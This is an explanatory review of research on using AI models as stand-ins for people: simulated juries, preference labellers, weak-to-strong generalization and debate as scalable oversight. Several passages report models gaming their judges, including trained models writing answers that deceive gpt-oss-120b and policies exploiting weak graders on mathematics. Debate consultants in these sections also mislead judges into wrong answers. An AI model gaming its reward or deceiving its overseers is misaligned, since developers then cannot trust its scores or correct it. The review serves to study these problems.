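Harrington and Stillwell conclude that even the best model is less consistent than jurors. But their human baseline of 2.03 is how far jurors were from the human average, so it measures the error from always predicting the average rating. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, two randomly chosen jurors would differ by about 2.03 × √2, or 2.9 points. GPT-4.1 predicted a juror's rating somewhat better than another juror's rating would have, Gemini about as well, and Claude worse. None of the models did as well as predicting the average, so the demographic details didn't help them enough to make up for their other errors.

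Claude's errors came mainly from the two versions of the confession that replaced William's name. Human jurors gave these versions an average of about 6 out of 10, presumably because William was the only other defendant in the room. Claude's averages were close to 2, and it often noted in its explanations that George hadn't mentioned William. On the other two versions taken together, Claude's average was close to the human one. GPT-4.1 inferred more often than Claude, as the jurors did, that "the other person" must be the man sitting next to George.

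Claude seems to have answered something closer to whether the statement proves William's guilt, as a cautious lawyer would ask. The jurors only had to say how much the statement increased their suspicion. The experiment included no lawyers, so it can't show whether Claude's ratings were close to theirs.

The evidence is mixed on whether the models were less accurate for some groups than for others. Claude's average error was larger for jurors with incomes below $25,000 (3.69) than for those with incomes of $100,000 or more (3.34), but Gemini's was smaller for the lower-income group (2.73, compared with 3.15). Claude underrated the evidence by 2.36 points for White jurors, 2.44 for Black jurors and 1.96 for Hispanic jurors. Harrington and Stillwell give two incompatible sets of figures for the difference between Gemini's Republican and Democratic jurors, so it is unclear whether Gemini exaggerated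 that difference.

They found that GPT-4.1 sometimes gave the same rating to everyone with a particular trait. In the version where George named William, it gave a 9 to all 46 Black jurors and all 64 jurors with incomes between $50,000 and $75,000. They interpret this as the model using identity as a rule. But this happened for several unrelated traits, and the rating was always 9, so a simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 gave nearly everyone a 9 in that version.

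### Following rules more strictly than people do

GPT-4o also followed rules strictly in an experiment originally run with 31 federal judges and a group of students. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had it decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The defendant's portrayal had influenced the judges more than precedent did, while the students had followed precedent and were little affected by sympathy. GPT-4o behaved like the students, and no prompt that Posner and Saran tried made it behave like the judges.

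Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's argument that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than professional judges unless law students are also better than the professionals. Posner and Saran consider it a strength that professional judges are willing to depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

This result complicates the premise that more capable models judge more like experts. GPT-4o had learned the rules that experts know, but it applied them as students do. A model can therefore have too much legal knowledge to pass for a lay person and still not judge like an experienced professional. The experiment had no lay panel, so it doesn't show whether ordinary people would have resembled the students or the experts.

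Rule-following may also explain why models' judgments sometimes match lay people's and sometimes don't. In the hidden-fee experiment, lay people took the written contract more literally than lawyers did, so a model that follows written rules would resemble lay people. In the sexual-assault trial, the students applied the standard of proof loosely, so such a model would differ from them. Neither result would depend on the model's legal knowledge.

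### Simulated deliberation

Jurors also discuss a case before they decide, which most of these experiments leave out. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* and UNC Hussman's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* describe a 2025 mock trial at the University of North Carolina with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. ChatGPT initially leaned towards guilty but switched to not guilty after receiving the other two models' responses, and the three acquitted the teenage defendant after nearly 13 minutes. The trial was based on a real case that ended in a finding of guilt, which an appeals court upheld.

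One trial gives little evidence of how often simulated juries would agree with human ones, but observers noticed that the models argued differently from human jurors. UNC School of Law's *From Brainstorming to Juror?* describes the models as recalling the law and facts in impressive detail, then returning repeatedly to whether the defendant had been an accomplice or merely present. They largely ignored other questions, such as whether he knew the other people involved. Jain, a critic of the exercise, pointed out that real jurors draw on their own lives, for instance by remembering how they made decisions at 15, and don't speak in polished arguments.

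Juries can also acquit someone they believe broke the law if they think the case should never have gone to court. Jain doubted that the models would do this. Posner and Saran's results offer some support for that doubt, since sympathy had little effect on GPT-4o's decisions even though it influenced professional judges.

A lack of variety would matter more in a jury than in a survey. If every juror had the students' 49 percent chance of voting guilty, the first vote of a 12-person jury would be unanimous only about once in 2,000 trials. Real first votes are unanimous more often than that because some cases are much clearer than others. With 12 copies of a model that convicts 1 percent of the time, the first vote would be unanimous in almost nine trials out of ten, so the jurors would usually have no disagreement to discuss. Personas or a mixture of models might produce more disagreement,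 but that would help only if the simulated jurors disagreed for reasons that real jurors have.

### Stronger and weaker models on the same cases

The legal experiments include a few comparisons of stronger and weaker models, but none changes only size. Sun and colleagues expected o1 to be less biased than GPT-4o because it reasons better, but it wasn't. It also responded more strongly than the other models to the number of accusers and the delay in reporting. GPT-4o's average guilt rating was 62, closer to the students' 59 than o1's 67. But o1's ratings varied more, and in that respect were slightly more like the students'.

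Harrington and Stillwell make the most direct argument for a weaker model. Of the three models in their main experiment, GPT-4.1 was the only one without built-in reasoning, and it came closest to the jurors. They suggest that Claude and Gemini overthought the task by working out what a person with certain traits should say. But the models came from three companies and differed in much more than reasoning. Harrington and Stillwell would also need to explain why overthinking led Claude to rate the evidence too low and Gemini to rate it too high. Running one model with reasoning on and off would have been a better test. Hu and colleagues did something similar with survey questions, and the scores hardly changed.

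Arbel's 12 models included some of the strongest then available and some smaller ones. He says there isn't enough evidence, or a theory, to predict how size affects these judgments, yet later remarks that advanced systems such as Llama 3 outperform weaker ones. In the hidden-fee experiment, Llama 3 70B, Gemini Pro and Mistral Medium consistently gave answers close to those of lay people. These three don't form an obvious group by strength, and Mistral Medium was not its developer's most capable model.

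One result in the consent experiment favours a weaker model. Like lay people, GPT-3.5 rated the shopper's consent as fuller when the lie was about the points, while the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo did not. But GPT-3.5 didn't reproduce the rest of the pattern, and a model can easily get the order of two averages right by chance.

The smallest model known to have done well in these experiments is Mistral 7B, an open model that Harrington and Stillwell trained on their roughly 1,200 human responses once their main experiment was over. After the training, its answers to several questions were statistically consistent with the human ones, and for some groups its error fell from 40 percent to less than 10 percent. It still struggled with subtler evidence and with groups that had few members in the data.

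This is a promising result for a model that anyone can run cheaply, but the larger models had no such training. Harrington and Stillwell also had too little data to set aside jurors for testing, and they used only four versions of the confession, so a model could do well by memorising the average answer to each. They trained their model on average or most common answers, which would teach it what a typical juror thinks but not how much jurors disagree. They plan to collect more than 5,000 responses and test the model on new jurors, but testing whether it has learned to judge evidence would also require new cases.

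Legal experiments usually include too few cases to show whether a weak model and lay people misjudge the same ones. Many people judge one case, or a few versions of it, which is a good way to measure whether a detail such as the defendant's race changes the verdict. To find out whether the mistakes match, researchers would need lay people and lawyers to judge perhaps a hundred short disputes, then give the same disputes to small and large models from one family, before and after post-training.

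## What kind of model should label preferences for alignment training

A simulated jury is useful only if it judges as the public would, but chatbot developers don't always want that from a model that labels preference data. They may want it to predict which of two answers users would prefer, or to identify which answer is better. These labels differ when users like an answer for a bad reason.

In the ibuprofen example, a labeller that predicts users' choices might have to pick the long, confident yes, while one that identifies the better answer should pick the short warning. A model's ignorance could help it predict what users will choose, but not identify the better answer. A company that wants to know whether customers will enjoy its chatbot needs labels that predict users' choices, while one that wants its chatbot to give sound medical advice needs labels that identify the better answer.

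### Labeller size and agreement with people

In an early test of labeller size, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The largest agreed with human labels 78.0 percent of the time, the middle one 73.8 percent and the smallest 62.7 percent. An earlier estimate put agreement between human raters on this dataset at 73 to 77 percent, but Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human rater was confident, which raises the models' agreement rates.

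The smaller models also had more position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because it comes first or second. Lee and colleagues had each labeller judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Averaging cancels this bias, but if a model chooses only by position, the average doesn't show which answer is better.

The labellers differed from each other more than the models trained on their labels did. Human evaluators preferred the model trained with the largest labeller to the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the smallest labeller and 73 percent for human labels. The largest labeller's result did not differ statistically significantly from either of the other two.

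How the researchers used the labeller mattered at least as much as its size. When the smallest model scored answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model, evaluators preferred the trained model to the starting model 74 percent of the time. In a separate test, evaluators rated 88 percent of answers harmless after training on the largest model's labels and 76 percent after training on human labels.

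PaLM 2 is now several generations old, so the exact percentages are out of date. In a newer test, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They treated the answer with more votes as the preferred one.

Size mattered most when one answer was objectively better. All the models got better at spotting deliberately flawed answers as they trained, and the larger ones did best. On pairs with a known correct answer, the smallest model improved on none of the six tests, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on harder ones, and the largest improved on all six. On people's subjective preferences, however, more training didn't help at any size, and the two larger models did about equally well.

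Wang and colleagues then trained the two larger models further on three sets of preference data. The table shows how often each model picked the answer that users of Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors compare chatbots) had preferred, and how often it picked the correct answer to a difficult knowledge question. The figures are adjusted for length and formatting. Guessing would score about 50 percent.

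| Further training data | Users' choice, 7B | Users' choice, 72B | Correct answer, 7B | Correct answer, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | 64.9% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 75.0% |
| 100,000 pairs | 63.9% | 66.9% | 66.7% | 75.1% |
| 800,000 pairs | 66.8% | 68.9% | 70.3% | 79.3% |

Making the model ten times larger improved its predictions of users' choices by two or three points and its recognition of correct answers by eight or nine. A developer who only needs to predict users' choices therefore loses little accuracy by using the smaller model, but the larger model is still the better proxy.

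### The taste for longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that can win users over without improving the answer. Wang and colleagues tested how much better a model predicted preferences when it also considered each answer's length, headings, lists and bold text. This greatly improved predictions of Chatbot Arena users' choices and GPT-4's labels, but barely improved them for HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators followed detailed guidelines.

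Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 annotators experts, but elsewhere describe them as trained annotators. They suggest that strict quality control may explain the result. If so, clear instructions can reduce the influence of length even when annotators have no professional knowledge of the subject.

Stack Exchange voters tended to prefer longer answers, but smaller models' predictions followed length more closely than the votes did. This dependence generally weakened as the models got larger and trained for longer. Early in training, a model could correctly predict 82 percent of the votes that favoured the longer answer but only 57 percent of those that favoured the shorter one.

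A weak model can share a lay preference and still be a poor proxy because it exaggerates the preference. For example, people usually prefer longer answers, but a weak model favors the longer answer even when people would prefer the shorter one.

Agreeable answers raise a similar problem. In Chi and colleagues' study, whether an answer endorsed a person's account hardly affected lay raters' approval. A labeller that penalised such endorsement might therefore improve a chatbot's advice but predict those raters' opinions less well.

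### Random noise and shared bias

Whether a labeller's mistakes are random or point the same way can matter more than how many it makes. Suppose 75 percent of raters prefer the better of two answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer's score is higher by

ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

Now someone flips a quarter of the labels at random. Three quarters of the correct labels stay correct, and a quarter of the incorrect ones become correct:

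0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

The better answer now wins 62.5 percent of the time, and its lead falls to 0.51. More generally, randomly flipping a share f of the labels multiplies the majority's margin over 50 percent by 1 − 2f, so random flips reverse the order only if they affect more than half the labels.

However, the noise means a developer needs about five times as many labels to establish the order with the same confidence at 62.5 percent as at 75 percent. It also makes training push less strongly towards the better answer. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, as in the earlier example, a lead of 1.10 multiplies the odds of giving the better answer by 9, while a lead of 0.51 multiplies them by only 2.8.

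A bias that raters share is harder to fix. If 60 percent of raters prefer the worse answer because it is longer, the better answer's lead is ln(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41. The majority of 11 labels would still favour the better answer about one time in four, but the majority of 1,001 almost never would, so collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of the wrong order. A reward model trained on many such pairs may also learn to score longer answers higher, including unlabelled ones.

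The more closely a weak model matches lay judgment, the less suitable it is for identifying the better answer, which is a problem for the argument in favour of weaker models. If its mistakes are random, it is a poor proxy for lay people, but a developer can compensate with more labels. If it makes the same mistakes as lay people, it predicts their choices well, but its labels train those mistakes into the next model.

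### Simulating the way human labels vary

Some researchers want synthetic labels for another purpose, to find out cheaply how a training method would behave with human labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for this in *AlpacaFarm* and found that it had to reproduce people's inconsistency as well as their average preferences.

In the first test, GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did (65 percent compared with 66 percent), but its choices were far more consistent. GPT-4 scored 0.10 on a measure of how often one label differed from the majority of three, while people scored 0.35.

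Dubois and colleagues then simulated disagreement between people with 13 annotators built from several OpenAI models and prompts. They also flipped 25 percent of the labels at random to simulate each person's inconsistency. The variability rose to 0.43, somewhat above the human level.

The added variability reproduced *over-optimisation*, in which a model's scores from the reward model keep rising while people's opinion of its answers stops improving and then declines. This happens because the reward model only estimates what people like, and with enough training, a model learns to give answers that the reward model overrates.

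Dubois and colleagues found over-optimisation when they used human labels and when they used the 13 noisy annotators. They didn't find it with the single GPT-4 prompt, so a researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. But GPT-4 also judged the results in that version of the experiment. If it had a preference that people didn't share, training could have exploited that preference without any visible decline.

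Crowdworkers then compared the trained models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The table shows how often they preferred each model.

| Source of the training labels | Win rate with crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with flipped labels | 43% |

The noisy annotators simulated human labelling more realistically, but training on their labels didn't improve on the starting model. Training on GPT-4's consistent labels produced a model that people liked more. The noisy annotators are therefore the better choice for studying human feedback, and GPT-4 is better for training the best chatbot.

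Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the crowdworkers' own labels were nearly as variable as the simulated ones and produced the best model. The crowdworkers who supplied the labels probably had much the same tastes as those who judged the results. Both groups preferred longer answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and picking the one the reward model scored highest out of 16 raised the average to 570.

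*AlpacaFarm* also shows that simulating lay raters doesn't require a weak model. It produced human-like variability by combining capable models and randomly flipping some of their labels. However, random flips don't reproduce specific lay misconceptions, such as a mistaken belief about ibuprofen.

### Small labellers trained on human labels

In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) used OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, to label pairs of chatbot answers for training larger models. Its labels matched the human labels 60.6 percent of the time, yet the larger models trained on them scored at least as high as those trained on human labels.

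Tao and Li started with about 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by crowdworkers. In the main experiment, they trained OPT-125M on half of the pairs, used it to label the other half, and then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its labels. They repeated this with other labellers and used a separate reward model to score the final models' answers.

| Labeller | Preparation | Score of the final model |
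|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | – | 4.63 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | Trained on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | Trained on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Trained on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | Prompt only | 4.52 |

All three smaller models in this table were trained on tens of thousands of human choices, while GPT-4 received only instructions. Training worked better than prompting, which fits the earlier results on simulated users and survey respondents, where suitable training helped a small model more than extra size did. Tao and Li didn't test an untrained small model, so the table is not evidence that one would be a good labeller.

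One of Tao and Li's checks casts doubt on the scores. They trained a model only on the OPT-125M labels that contradicted the crowdworkers' choices. It still scored 1.79 points higher than the model before any fine-tuning, compared with 2.61 points higher when they used all the labels.

The separate reward model agreed with OPT-125M on 44 percent of these disputed pairs, so by that measure the labels were slightly worse than coin tosses. They still produced more than two thirds of the improvement, though much of it probably came from an earlier step, in which the model learned to imitate the chosen answers. When nearly random labels work this well, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between labellers are weak evidence of which labels are best.

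A follow-up by Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, gives more weight to pairs about which a small labeller is confident. If the labeller gives its chosen answer a probability p of being preferred, the weight is

weight = 2 × (p − 0.5)

A pair with p at 75 percent gets a weight of 0.5, and a pair with p at 50 percent gets a weight of 0. In an initial experiment on conversations, models did best when trained on only the most confident 30 percent of a small labeller's choices. With weighting, labellers trained on 20 or 30 percent of the human data produced better models than the human labels did.

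These results again depend on a reward model's scores instead of people's opinions, and Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once. The human labels had no weights, so some of the benefit may come from ignoring pairs that are nearly equal in quality, which a developer could do with human labels too. Confidence doesn't protect against shared bias, because a labeller that has learned to favour length may be most confident when one answer is much longer.

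A weak labeller can be useful because preference training depends on the difference between two answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that this training can improve a model even when the preferred answer is itself weak. If the preferred answer is generally the better one, a labeller can be wrong about pairs that are close in quality without doing much harm. OPT-125M made most of its mistakes on such pairs.

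### When training exploits the labeller

A model in training can also learn to give answers that its labeller wrongly approves. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested this on school mathematics problems, where anyone can check whether an answer is right. Small Qwen2.5 models learned to solve the problems, and judges of different sizes, which did not see the official answers, rewarded solutions they considered correct.

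The table shows the share of test solutions that each judge accepted and the share that were correct, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Accepted, before → after | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Official answers | – | 61% → 65% |

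Every judge accepted more of the model's solutions after training, but none made the model noticeably better at mathematics. The weakest judge did the most damage, accepting nearly everything by the end while the number of correct solutions fell by almost a third. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

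Judges of the same size can differ in robustness. When a smaller model was being trained, OLMo 2 7B went from accepting 59 percent of solutions to accepting 94 percent, while Qwen2.5 7B went only from 47 to 58 percent. The experiments were small, with 200 test problems and two to four runs for each combination of model and judge. They also tested judgments of correctness, so they don't show whether a weak judge would be as easy to exploit when it predicts users' tastes.

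Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied more open-ended requests. They treated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of true preferences and trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. Only some of these judges reasoned before scoring.

After this training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well. But when non-reasoning judges supplied the rewards, the trained models' scores from their own judge rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Models trained with reasoning judges got high scores from both. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters produced a better result than a non-reasoning one with 14 billion.

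Another advantage of the reasoning judges, which Liu and colleagues found essential, was that they learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. But the trained models got their high scores by learning to write answers that deceived gpt-oss-120b instead of doing what the user asked, and the same approach deceived GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark. No people rated the answers, so the study doesn't show which judge would have produced the chatbot that users liked best.

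### How many true labels a judge can save

Developers also need reliable labels to measure the finished model. They can reduce the number by having a judge score many answers, then correcting its average with a smaller set of answers that have both a true score and a judge's score:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (true score − judge's score) on the small set

The correction removes the judge's bias but leaves random error, which depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied answers that either pass or fail. They prove that, even with unlimited free scores from the judge, no unbiased method can make each true label worth more than

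1 / (1 − ρ²)

true labels used alone. A weighted version of the correction above reaches this limit.

Their main theorem applies when the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model passes. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so using the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed. A developer who would have needed 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs at least 500.

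For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge scores 90 of the 100 correctly. At best, the judge might flag all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones. Half of its flags would be false alarms, ρ² would be 0.44, and the developer would need about 556 true labels instead of 1,000. A judge that approved every answer would also score 90 correctly, but it wouldn't reduce the number of true labels needed.

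Actual savings are usually smaller. When Dorner and colleagues used leading models of the time as judges on two benchmarks, each true label combined with the judge's labels was worth less than two true labels alone in nearly every case. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than its judges. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model can raise the limit from two to four, so a strong judge is more useful for measuring a weak model than the other way round.

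Without the correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes/no questions, and each correctly answers all the questions the judge would get right, plus some the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model receives the lowest score.

The theorem applies to crowdworkers whose labels stand in for those of experts. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. The true labels are the ones that meet the developer's chosen standard. If the aim is to predict users' choices, those choices are the true labels, and an expert could be the biased judge.

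The formula for ρ also gives a rough estimate of how much a larger labeller helps when comparing two chatbots. If each chatbot wins half the time and the labeller errs equally in both directions, ρ equals 2 × agreement − 1. At the agreement rates Lee and colleagues measured, the largest PaLM 2 model could save about 31 percent of the human labels and the smallest about 6 percent.

### What to check before choosing a labeller

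A developer should first decide whose judgment the labels are meant to represent, then have those people label a few hundred pairs. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the labellers should be physicians, since crowdworkers and experts can disagree almost completely. With 400 pairs, an agreement rate of about 70 percent has a margin of error of around 4.5 points. That is enough to distinguish the largest PaLM 2 labeller from the smallest, but not a labeller with 65 percent agreement from one with 66 percent.

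The developer should also use the same pairs to check whether the labeller tends to favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever is longer, more confident or more flattering to the user. Pairs whose better answer is shorter are especially useful, because a labeller that relies on length will get them wrong. If the mistakes favour each kind of answer about equally often, more labels may be enough to average them out. If they mostly favour one kind, the developer needs different instructions, further training or another labeller.

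A small model trained on some of the human labels is worth testing alongside a large one that only receives a prompt. The small model may predict users nearly as well for far less money. If the aim is to reward correct answers, however, the evidence favours the strongest judge the developer can afford.

A labeller that agrees with people on a fixed set of pairs may stop agreeing with them once a model is trained against it. The developer should do a short training run and have people from the chosen group compare answers from several stages of it. If their approval falls while the labeller's scores keep rising, the model is learning to produce answers that score well with the labeller but that these people like less.

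## Weak models as substitutes for human overseers in experiments

Chatbot users can read two answers and say which they prefer, but supervision is harder when a system produces work that nobody available can judge properly, such as a million lines of complicated code. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways to supervise such systems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simple method in which people discussed difficult questions with an unreliable model. The participants did much better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

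Many later experiments replaced human overseers with a model weaker than the one it supervises. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* to save money and run experiments faster. A researcher can use the weak model to choose between two supervision methods as long as the weak model and people do better with the same method. If a developer trains a system on the weak model's labels instead of human labels, the individual verdicts also need to match.

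### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what a capable model learns from a supervisor that makes more mistakes than it would. They used base models from the GPT-4 family, and "weaker" here means trained with less compute, in the most extreme case about ten million times less. The experiment had three steps:

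1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and measured its accuracy.
2. The small model labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

The *performance gap recovered* compares the three accuracies:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

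The student is the large model trained on labels from the small model, its supervisor. The ceiling is the accuracy of a copy of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student is right 75 percent of the time, and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied every label, including the wrong ones, would recover none of it.

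Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every test, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, they recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors and sometimes over 40 percent with supervisors closer to their own strength. On predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT, the task most like what human raters do now, they usually recovered only about 10 percent.

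Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student during training for being confident in its own predictions, even when the supervisor's labels contradicted them. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

### Whether people's mistakes are easier to copy

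These results apply to human supervision only if a strong model learns from a person's labels much as it learns from a small model's. Researchers still rely on this analogy, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the weak model as simulating human supervision. Burns and colleagues themselves warn that a strong model may copy people's mistakes more readily than a small model's.

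If a human supervisor's labels reflect a common misconception, a strong student model may learn to predict the supervisor's answer instead of the correct one. Its pretraining data includes text by many writers who think that lightning never strikes the same place twice, so it has already been trained to predict errors of this kind. It has had much less training at predicting a small model's errors, such as the claim that aluminium melts at 66 degrees, which probably none of those writers believe.

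The experiments offer some support for this concern. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the longer, earlier version of the paper, describes preliminary tests in which students did better when the supervisor's mistakes were harder to imitate. If people's mistakes are easier to imitate than weak models' mistakes, experiments with weak models will make human supervision look more effective than it is.

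Burns and colleagues also point out that the strong models may have seen similar tasks in their training text, whereas a future system may have abilities that no human text describes, and these could be harder to bring out. This would also make the results too optimistic, but using human supervisors would not fix the problem, because it lies with the strong model being trained.

Another reason for caution is that Burns and colleagues trained their small supervisor models on correct answers for each task, which could remove a misconception that an untrained person would still hold. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) acknowledges a related limitation, that its method for handling unreliable labels may not cope with the subjectivity and variability of human labels.

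On the other hand, people may know useful things that a strong model doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters to supervise models of 7 to 9 billion on 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more on tasks where their original mistakes differed more from their supervisors'. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy.

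Goel and colleagues then looked at questions that the supervisor got right but the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42 percent of these correctly, so they had learned something new from the supervisor. Across the tasks, accuracy averaged 79.2 percent for supervisors, 82.5 percent for students and 86.3 percent for strong models trained on correct answers. By Burns and colleagues' formula, the students recovered about 46 percent of the gap between the supervisors and those strong models.

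A lay person's knowledge probably overlaps less with a strong model's than a small model's does, which would make human labels more useful. But human mistakes are easy to copy, which would make the labels less useful. Both sets of experiments used only models as supervisors, so they can't show which effect is larger.

Burns and colleagues suggest having people label examples outside their expertise, and the longer version of their paper proposes checking whether eight- or nine-year-old children supervising the strongest models would give similar results. Tao and Li came fairly close to such a test when they compared crowdworkers with a tiny labeller, and the models trained on their labels scored about the same. But the task was to judge preferences, which had no independent correct answers, so they could not measure how far each model surpassed its supervisor.

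### Debate with model and human judges

Some oversight methods try to help the supervisor judge more accurately. In *debate*, two copies of a capable model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Proponents hope that debaters will find it easier to expose a false claim than to defend one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can ask it questions.

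In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested both methods with model judges and human judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote from the story, and a tool showed the judge whether each quotation was genuine. "Weaker" here means having less information, and a weaker judge could be the same model as the debaters. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

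| Method | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both model and human judges, compared with giving them only the question. Consultancy raised people's accuracy by 18 points but the models' by only 6. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore 22 points with model judges and 10 with human ones. A study with only model judges would have ranked the methods in the same order as one with people, but would have overstated debate's advantage over consultancy by a factor of about two.

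Other findings from model judges did not hold for human judges. Letting the judge question the debaters lowered accuracy for every model judge but made no difference to human accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in its verdicts, while people judging debates were underconfident. People's confidence also helped predict whether their verdicts were correct. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts given with at least 75 percent confidence, 65 percent of the questions remained, and 94 percent of those verdicts were correct.

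Weaker models were worse substitutes for these human judges. People judged debates more accurately than GPT-4-Turbo, the most accurate model judge, so a less capable model's results would have been further from the human ones. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, gave them several weeks of practice and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, so these judges were not typical lay raters.

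Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks with four model judges and no human judges. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and three of the judges were generally less capable than the debaters. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, it often convinced judges even when it chose a wrong one, and debate made judges better at noticing wrong choices. Incorrect consultants similarly misled human judges in a study by Khan and colleagues.

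Whether debate was better than no help depended on the task and the judge. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On mathematics, science and logic questions with no hidden text, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, both did worse with debate. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about debate by choosing a different model to represent people.

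Kenton and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation. They suspect that models have little practice judging debates because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly. If so, people could benefit from debate on tasks where these models didn't.

### Newer comparisons with people

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 human judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. Debate between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

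GPT-4o was right 69.8 percent of the time when it judged debates without a persona, almost exactly as often as the human participants. Model judges with personas that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent. Rahman and colleagues see this as a promising sign that such judges could supervise advanced models. But the personas failed to simulate the participants, because they made the judges considerably more accurate than the people they imitated.

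*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of human and weaker-model judges, and the people did better. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The study included five experiments and 507 human judges.

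| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
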